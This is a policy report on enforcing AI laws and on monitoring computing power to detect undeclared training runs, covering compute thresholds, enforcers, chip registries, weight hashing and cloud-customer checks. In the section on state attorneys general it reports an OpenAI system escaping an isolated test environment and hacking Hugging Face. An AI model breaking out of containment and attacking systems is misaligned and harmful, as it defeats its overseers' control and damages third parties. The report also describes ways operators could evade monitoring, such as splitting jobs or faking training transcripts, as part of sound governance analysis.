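# Enforcing Rules on AI Misuse Locally and Nationally, and Monitoring Computing Power to Detect Covert Training

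## What the rules cover and who enforces them

Public authorities have two broad ways of controlling what people do with powerful AI models. The first is to police misuse by investigating people who have used AI tools to commit fraud, break into networks or make abusive images. The second is to monitor the equipment used to train the models, which people in the field call "compute governance" ("compute" means computing power). Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so an authority that knows who buys, rents and houses such chips in bulk has some idea of who could be building one.

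Lawmakers wrote most of the existing rules with a handful of very large companies in mind. It is far less clear how the rules apply to small actors (individuals, groups and small firms without the computing power of a leading AI laboratory), especially when they train or run a model without telling anyone.

### Training a model and running one

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a computer starts with roughly random weights, has the model predict a piece of data (such as the next word of a text), measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of data, and the whole computation is called a training run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a model weight in much the same way, as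 a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to give it a new skill or change its behaviour, usually with far less computing power than the original training run. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

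A developer pays for the large training run once. The resulting weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run or fine-tune the model on a small fraction of the chips used to train it.

### Three different things to stop

An undeclared training run is a large computation that its operator hides from an authority entitled to know about it. The run may not have harmed anyone yet. It leaves physical and commercial traces: chips, electricity use, cooling and invoices.

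People who run a powerful model outside any supervised service leave much less evidence of misuse. Most people use advanced models through a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and comply with court orders. No company has that control over someone with a private copy of the weights, whether the copy came from a public download, a theft or their own training run. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a known gap in the rules.

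The rules also cover harmful acts committed with AI, such as fraud, computer intrusion and threats. Most of these acts were already crimes before AI, and they usually have a victim who can complain.

Harmful acts, hidden training runs and the private running of models often occur separately. Someone who commits fraud with an ordinary chatbot subscription has committed a harmful act, but has not trained a model in secret or run one outside a supervised service. A laboratory that secretly trains an enormous model and never uses or releases it has hidden a training run without hurting anyone. Someone who sorts their email with a downloaded model at home is outside any supervised service, but gives the police no reason to investigate. Compute thresholds cover training and criminal law covers harmful acts, but hardly any law deals specifically with running a model privately.

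### The compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It is attractive because a developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

The European Union has the lowest of the main thresholds. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one suited to many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will, and must then assess and reduce the risks. The provisions on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), but the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access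 to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

It is unclear how strictly the AI Office will enforce the rules. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice of tool, and expects to intensify them now that it can impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Dialogue is a reasonable way to deal with a company that has a compliance department, but it is of little use against a provider that never contacted the office.

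California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the penalties, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. The penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Annual public reports on incidents, with names removed, start on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

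New York's RAISE Act starts the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, and it now defines a "large" developer by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

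| Law | Threshold | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | AI Office of the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
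| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services handles filings | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has followed with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) highlights the one respect in which the law goes further than similar state laws: outside auditors must examine developers' safety practices every year.

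### Who falls outside them

Under the New York text, a "person" can be an individual or a "group of persons acting in concert", so small size alone does not exempt anyone. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has begun to and intends to use that much. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but the person must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves. On the plain wording, someone who fine-tunes another developer's giant model with little computing power is therefore not a frontier developer.

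A frontier developer also counts as large if its revenues, together with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it deploys a new model, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts. The attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes that state's penalty as also covering only large developers.

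New York's regulator can also charge $1,000 a day to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing. The act doesn't define "large frontier model", but only large developers have to file, so a court would probably apply the fine only to them.

The rules on stolen weights are similarly light. Under the RAISE Act, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not by itself have to be reported, although police would most want to know about it at that stage.

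All of this is deliberate. Transparency laws rest on the idea, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues, that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so mandatory disclosure is the right place to start. That seems fair for companies with products to sell and a reputation to lose, but a group that means to stay hidden will not publish a safety framework. Legislators anticipated this problem in a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, whose findings include a warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

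A more basic limit is that a training run can be called "covert" only where the law requires someone to declare it. The EU's notification duty comes closest to such a requirement. New York's filing identifies the company and its owners but does not list its training runs, and California's duties are mainly to publish safety practices and report incidents.

### The federal government, then and now

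The US government once required companies to declare large training runs, so hiding one would itself have been a violation. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had the Commerce Department require companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones, along with the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second also had to report the clusters' existence and location.

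President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His own order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, uses classified tests of skill at cyber operations to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

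The new framework resembles the old mandatory requirement less closely than PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, suggested. Biden's requirement was triggered by computing power, which an outsider might hope to estimate from chips and electricity, whereas Trump's framework is triggered by a model's measured ability, which nobody can test without having the model. A cyber test has the advantage of catching a dangerous model that took little computing power to train, but only if the developer submits it for testing, which the framework doesn't require.

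The 2026 order does affect small actors through criminal law. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under the existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. This applies regardless of how much computing power went into the tool.

### Who does what

City police learn of the harmful act first, because victims report to them. They can seize devices and seek records from the companies whose services a suspect used. They have no role in compute thresholds and little reason to know that these exist. City attorneys bring civil suits. California's unfair-competition law, for instance, lets the attorneys of the largest cities sue on behalf of the public, which is useful against a business whose conduct is harmful but hard to prosecute.

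State attorneys general do more than anyone else in the American system to enforce the rules, using both the frontier statutes and older consumer-protection law, although the Trump administration has tried since 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws. In November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, set up the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, help enforce laws on chatbots and on intimate images made with AI, and lend technical expertise to the office's other investigations. That expertise may matter most in small cases, since few local investigators have it. Attorneys general from both parties have also formed a joint task force, which Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*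 describes as a standing forum for following the technology and developing basic safeguards.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone furthest against a frontier developer. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued. He calls the company a public nuisance under state law and its safety promises deceptive, and he wants a judge to order changes and take away any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Public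 nuisance law long predates AI statutes, so a state can use it without waiting for a statutory threshold to apply. But OpenAI had announced the incident itself, so the case is no evidence that a state can find a developer that keeps quiet.

National police and federal prosecutors handle crimes that cross state lines or national borders, which include most serious hacking and much fraud. Export-control agencies, such as the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, decide which advanced chips may leave the country and who may receive them. These agencies know more than any police force about where chips go, but their authority is over exports, so they have few grounds to act against someone who buys chips and trains a model within the country.

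The remaining enforcers are the dedicated AI regulators, which are new and small. New York's is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it has opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In Europe, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the law now also covers some harmful uses directly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists new prohibitions, in application since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child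 sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent. Of all these bodies, the AI Office is best placed to pursue an undeclared training run, but its main powers (requests for information, access to the model, orders to reduce risk) depend on already knowing who the provider is.

### How many chips it takes

Simple arithmetic shows who could cross a threshold at all. Take a chip that can do about 10^15 FLOP per second. In a real training run chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume 40% use:

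10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day

10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. Reaching the EU threshold takes about 2,900 chips working for 100 days. Reaching the threshold in California and New York takes ten times as many, about 29,000 chips, over the same period.

| Chips available | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
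|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 99 years | 990 years |
| 100 | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 3,000 | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 30,000 | 10 days | 96 days |

At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 290,000 chip-days would cost about $14 million, and the larger run about $140 million. These figures exclude staff, data and failed attempts.

These figures depend on the speed of the chips. With chips two and a half times as fast, it would take only about 1,160 running for 100 days to reach the EU threshold. Because the threshold in the statute stays the same, each new generation of chips lets somewhat smaller buyers reach it, and a monitoring scheme that counted chips without accounting for their speed would slowly go out of date.

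For now, only those with a great deal of capital can reach 10^26 FLOP, but they don't need revenue. A start-up with no sales could spend $140 million of its investors' money on such a run. In New York it would then have duties to publish and report, but would face no penalty from the attorney general for ignoring them. A well-funded company of quite modest size could reach the EU threshold. A group with a hundred chips would fall far short of both thresholds. In 100 days it could manage about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the EU threshold. If it has a more powerful model than that would allow, it almost certainly got the weights from someone else.

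## Theory: how monitoring could reveal an undeclared training run

Most proposals for finding an undeclared training run start with the chips. Training a model takes data, code and computing power. Data and code are files, which people can copy in seconds without altering the original. Chips are easier to track because each one is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, and manufacturers know how many they have shipped.

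*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable, because thousands of chips draw a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. Computation is quantifiable, and the supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

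In practice, quantifiability is the weakest of these properties. Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as "easily measured, reported, and verified". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union, the United States under Biden's order and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. A regulator can easily multiply chips by hours, but only if it already knows about the chips. Sastry and colleagues also concede that some narrow but dangerous models need little computing power, and they would exempt small-scale computing from the controls.

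### Shavit's scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model DeepMind trained in 2022, developed the idea into a full monitoring scheme. Chips would occasionally record the weights they hold, developers would later prove what training had produced those weights, and inspectors would track every advanced chip from the factory onwards. Shavit intended the scheme both for governments overseeing their own companies and for countries checking on one another. He assumed that a developer would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply, but might be as skilled as a government hacking team.

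A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips during training, and each chip's piece changes with every training update. Under the scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would freeze the chip at random moments, copy its piece of the weights into storage that the developer controls, and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula derives from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can work out the file from the string. The hash therefore gives an inspector a fingerprint of the weights without revealing them.

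For this to work, the chip must accept only approved firmware, the firmware must be able to find the weights in memory, and tampering must leave visible traces. Nvidia set some precedent by using firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. But Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so he wants people to inspect chips in person. He also had no reliable way for firmware to tell a training job from other work, such as a climate simulation. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only chips whose owners let inspectors monitor them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

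A hash shows only that a chip once held certain numbers. To give it meaning, the developer must keep a "training transcript" of each run: the settings, the random seed, the data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would then ask for the transcript that leads to the recorded weights. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so they would pick a few stretches at random. For each one they would start from a saved copy W_i, repeat the next k updates with the listed data, and compare the result W′ with the developer's next saved copy:

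‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

The left-hand side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The small allowance ε is needed because hardware noise makes even identical runs produce slightly different weights. The whole check would run on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world, so the developer would not have to hand over its data or model.

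Checking a training transcript by repeating short stretches of it is the least finished part of the scheme. Shavit borrowed the method from "proof-of-learning", a technique for settling who owns a model. That technique assumes a cheat who has only the finished weights, whereas inspectors would be checking a developer who knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost on a false one. Shavit defined the stronger proof that inspectors would need, called it "proof-of-training-transcript", and left it as an open problem. He also suggested partial safeguards, such as having developers commit to their data and settings before training starts and letting inspectors keep some of their tests secret.

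Even the easier problem has proved hard. According to *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts proof-of-learning for scientists, later researchers have constructed logs that pass the check using less computation than honest training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the most encouraging progress. Its system takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update, adds it to a signed chain of records, and replays a random sample of updates. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory at the largest size. That slowdown is still large by the standard of Shavit, who thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

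The fast version of their system also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machine. More importantly for covert training, Liu and Sharma built the system for researchers who want others to believe them. Someone hiding a run would not produce a certificate, and only a record on the chip or some outside clue would lead an inspector to ask for one.

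Inspectors can sample chips fairly only if they have a list of all of them, so the scheme also needs a chip registry. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make sufficiently advanced chips. Monitors would count the chips at these factories, follow them to their final owners, and record every resale. During an inspection, inspectors would use a chip's serial number to confirm that the owner still had it. Because the factories are in several countries, no country could run the registry alone, and Shavit expected a consortium of governments to do it.

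A registry would also start late, because by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places no government could identify. Even if each of those chips ran at a third of 10^15 FLOP per second, about 8,700 of them could reach the EU threshold in 100 days at 40% use. Shavit acknowledges that such chips set a minimum size of run that the scheme can detect. That minimum should rise or fall with the number of old chips still in service, which nobody knows exactly.

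### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a share f of the chips on the list took part in a hidden run, and that inspectors choose n chips at random. Each choice misses the run with probability 1 − f. All n choices miss it with probability (1 − f)^n, so:

chance of catching at least one chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips took part in an undeclared training run, inspectors need about 3/f random inspections for a 95% chance of catching at least one of those chips. That means 300 inspections if 1% of the chips took part, and about 30,000 if 0.01% did. The same formula works for any random check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies it to records of data traffic, where 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records.

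The number of inspections needed to find a small run depends almost entirely on how many chips are in the pool being searched. A run on 100 chips in a data centre with 10,000 uses 1% of them, so 300 inspections are enough. If inspectors have to search a national stock of a million chips, the same run uses only 0.01%, and finding it takes 30,000 inspections. A tip that identifies the right data centre therefore cuts the number of inspections by 99%.

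Shavit's own formula adds a complication: a chip that took part is evidence only if it saved a record at the right time. Let H be the compute threshold in FLOP, a the FLOP that one chip performs per day, T the length of the run in days, and C the number of chips in the pool. The share that took part is then H/(aTC). If a chip saves r records a day on average, at random times, the chance that it saves at least one during a monitoring period of T_m days is 1 − e^(−r·T_m). With one record every ten days and a monitoring period of 30 days, that comes to 95%. The chance q that a single inspection succeeds is the product of the two:

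q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−r·T_m))

To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must check s chips in each monitoring period, where:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × T_m/T

The last factor appears because a long run passes through several rounds of inspection, so a developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer. A smaller share of the chips is used in the run, but each of those chips is subject to more rounds. Shavit calculates that the chance of detection drops by less than 5% even if the run takes a hundred times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance. To a good approximation, detection depends on the total computation in the run compared with the capacity of the pool.

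Shavit worked out the number of inspections per year for a 90% chance of detection, assuming chips that run at a full 10^15 FLOP per second:

| Training compute | Pool of 1,000 chips | Pool of 100,000 chips | Pool of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, a 2020 model) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP (just under the EU threshold) | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP (just over the California and New York threshold) | Out of reach for the pool | 60 | 6,020 |

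The workload in the bottom row is quite manageable. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could detect a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, allowing for chips three times as fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

A group with a hundred chips could complete a run of the size in the top row in about three months. To find it in a pool of 10 million, inspectors would have to check almost a quarter of all the chips every year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 2,400 inspectors. Detection is somewhat harder than this calculation implies, because a record from early in a run, when the run is still below the threshold, does not prove a violation. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, although inspectors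 can compensate by planning inspections around a lower threshold.

The formulas also assume that an inspection always recognises a chip used in the undeclared run. If inspectors recognise only half of these chips, perhaps because some false transcripts pass, they need about twice as many inspections. Chips missing from the list cannot be selected, however many inspections there are.

Looking for missing chips takes much less work than reading their records. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion (its transfer to a buyer or country not allowed to have it) within six months, provided that larger sites get more visits. So few are needed because an inspector at a data centre can count whole racks of servers. This would still stretch the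 US Bureau of Industry and Security, which makes about 1,500 checks a year on controlled goods of every kind, because two million chips alone would require 1,680 inspections a year. Counting chips also cannot show what they have been computing.

### Jobs split across several providers

Many developers rent their chips from a compute provider, such as a cloud company, which keeps records of what they use. If only jobs above a certain size must be reported, a customer can avoid reporting by splitting one job into parts that each stay below the limit. This is called "structuring", a term from banking, where customers break up large transactions for the same reason. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could detect structuring by pooling their records.

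Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. They also assume that these providers verify who their customers are, report large jobs to one another or to a central body, and can measure each job without looking inside it. The shared data would include the hardware a customer requested and for how long, the traffic between machines and to the outside, and the energy used. Providers already collect most of this data for billing and maintenance. Customers' code and training data would stay private, and an identifier could replace a customer's name. The main missing piece is the sharing, which Seferis and Fist regard as a political problem more than a technical one.

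Each provider would first sort its own jobs by type (workload classification). It would compare each job's total FLOP, FLOP per second and bandwidth between machines with a limit for each measure. A job above all three limits would count as training, a job above one or two as "potentially training", and a job below all three as something else. The limit on total FLOP would be far lower than the legal threshold, for instance 10^24 instead of 10^26, so that the parts of a split training run would still exceed it.

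The next stage is to add up each customer's suspicious jobs. Jobs that follow one another count together. So do simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, because the parts of a single training run normally have to send each other updates. An inspection follows if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Seferis and Fist consider a longer delay "effectively safe", since frontier models will have advanced by then.

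Seferis and Fist base their case on the sound observation that dividing a job among several accounts does not reduce the arithmetic that training requires. A customer can disguise a job by adding activity but cannot remove the necessary computation, so neither tactic can bring a measured total that exceeds the limit back under it. However, they argue from cases and did not run the method on real records. They point out that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training.

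The calculation depends on how each provider sorts its jobs. If one provider labels part of a split run as something other than training, that part is left out of the total, and no one looking at the total would notice. Seferis and Fist therefore set the limits low and accept more false alarms, which they think will be manageable because so few companies can pay for frontier training. That seems optimistic, since a job has to exceed only one limit to attract suspicion, and a busy chatbot service or a large weather simulation could easily do so. Better sorting would help, and there is some evidence that it is possible. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated power readings.

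The method also has gaps in coverage. It adds up jobs by customer, so providers must recognise when different accounts belong to the same customer. It does not cover developers who train on their own chips. The assumption of fewer than ten providers is also more plausible for a run of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^25, because far more firms can supply 3,000 chips than 30,000. Seferis and Fist admit that the method fails if the parts of a run can train almost without exchanging data. Recent advances in distributed training, the subject of *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), are therefore an important test of their argument.

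This method would not catch a small actor, even if every provider cooperated fully. If a group rents a hundred chips for 100 days, the bandwidth between its machines might get the job labelled as potential training, but its total compute would fall far short of the EU threshold. Its speed would also be too low, since reaching even 10^25 FLOP in three years takes about 260 chips. The providers would have a record of the job, which could help an investigator later, but nothing in the method would prompt anyone to look at it.

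### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from four ways a developer could cheat. The developer could describe a declared job falsely, declare a job that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, run an undeclared job on machines the authorities know about, or use machines they do not know about. The paper then describes six "layers", each of which could in principle deal with all four. Using several would protect against the failure of any one.

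The six layers were designed for agreements between states, where a foreign government has to let the inspectors and devices in. Within a country, the legislature can order companies to admit them, so a national authority could in principle use all six without a treaty. The layers differ much more in how soon they could work than in whether a national authority could use them.

| Layer | How it could reveal an undeclared run | Use at home without a treaty |
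|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they have done | Not yet: needs secure chips, and perhaps replacement of old ones |
| Network taps | Devices log data passing between chips, for comparison with declared jobs | Not yet: needs further design and a legal duty to install them |
| Analog sensors | Meters show whether chips used more power than the declared jobs explain | Possible at known data centres after more testing, with a legal duty |
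| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations, with legal protection or rewards | Available now |
| Interviews of staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Available now, given a power to question staff |
| Intelligence activities | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications or computer access | Available now, within domestic law |

Features built into a chip would give the clearest view of what it has done, but Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about their security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip meter that counts FLOP, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, plus four more years before enough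 chips have it.

Taps and sensors work without new AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a tap that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre, which makes it hard for an operator to send out the results of an undeclared job. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Sensors are further along. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports good results on a real chip, although training during the initial calibration could blind the monitor without raising an alarm. Both kinds of device monitor only known sites. For hidden sites, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors track chips from the factory, as Shavit suggested, or that servers be locked so that they cannot do prohibited work.

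The designers of these layers had to allow for a state that might conspire with its own chipmakers and cloud companies. A national regulator investigating a private firm can usually get honest records from the firm's suppliers, so cruder methods may be good enough. Baker and colleagues list 15 such supplementary methods, including financial audits, satellite images and workload classification. They consider classification too coarse to verify compliance, whereas Seferis and Fist base their whole method on it. The two positions are compatible because Seferis and Fist only need to know that a job might be training, while Baker and colleagues want to know which model it trained and on what data.

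The layers that depend on people are ready soonest because they need no new technology, and intelligence work does not need the developer's cooperation. But they work best against large organisations, where many people know about the work. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. A small group may have no one outside its inner circle to report it or contradict its story. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for several months, and they doubt that staff reports or analog sensors would be reliable for detecting small-scale use of a frontier model. They think chip features and network taps might be reliable, but those two layers are the furthest from being ready.

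## Rules on paper: tracking who buys and rents computing power

Chip sellers and cloud companies already keep customer records for business reasons, so a legislature could order them to check who their customers are and report the large ones long before chip features or network taps are ready. American officials and members of Congress have drafted several such rules since 2021, almost all of which concern foreign customers.

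### The cloud rule of January 2024

The idea came from efforts to stop hackers. In January 2021 President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreigners who open accounts with American cloud companies. Biden's 2023 order on AI added reports on foreign customers who rent American machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) combined the two. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banks' term for identity checks.)

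The proposal covers companies that rent out computing power on which customers run their own software. Before opening an account, the company would have to determine whether the customer and its beneficial owners (anyone who holds at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it) are US persons. If any of them is foreign, the company would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also verify the customer's identity and keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or falls out of use. The proposal sets no minimum size and includes free trials, so a student in Lisbon renting one server would face the same basic check as a company renting 10,000 chips.

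Separately, the company would have 15 days to tell Commerce about any deal that could let a foreign person train a large model with potential uses in hacking. The report would give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the weights. The duty would begin when the company has "knowledge" of such a deal, which in export law includes awareness of a high probability. One example in the proposal is an American firm that invests in a foreign start-up by giving it cloud credits and has reason to believe the start-up will use them to train such a model.

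Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A wilful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. These penalties mainly target cloud companies, but a customer who lied to one might also be liable, because the text forbids false statements that reach the department through another person.

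The proposal's weak point is that it specified the paperwork in detail but not how large a training run must be to require a report. Commerce left the technical definition of a reportable model to later "interpretive rules", so a cloud company could not tell whether a run of 10^23 FLOP or 10^26 FLOP would trigger a report. The law firm DWT notes that the department also asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer is training a model.

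One clause is a step towards the pooled records that Seferis and Fist need to detect structuring. Commerce could exempt a company from the identity checks, but not the training reports, if the company ran a good programme against abuse. In deciding, the department would consider whether the company had joined a consortium for sharing data while protecting privacy. But the consortium's purpose was to catch malicious cyber activity, and no provision would have it add up a customer's training compute across companies.

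### What replaced it

Commerce had not finalised the rule by March 2025 and appears never to have done so. In January 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill to require the identity checks by statute, which would have been largely unnecessary if they were already in force. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 removed the main basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could still revive them.

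Gottheimer's draft, from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), has four pages of operative text and is much thinner than the 2024 proposal. Cloud companies would verify the identity of foreign customers. If a customer had links to a "specified foreign entity", a category borrowed from the tax code, the company would pass the verification to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. Commerce would have to bar any such customer it found using the service for malicious cyber activity. The draft sets no size threshold and no penalty of its own. According to its title, the draft aims to find out whether these entities are using American data centres to train AI models, but it does not require cloud companies to report training runs.

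In June 2026 Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Companies that want to report may welcome the legal protection, but a company that depends on the suspected customer for revenue has a strong reason not to report.

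### Controls on remote access

Export controls are the other way to reach the same customers. For years they had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts.

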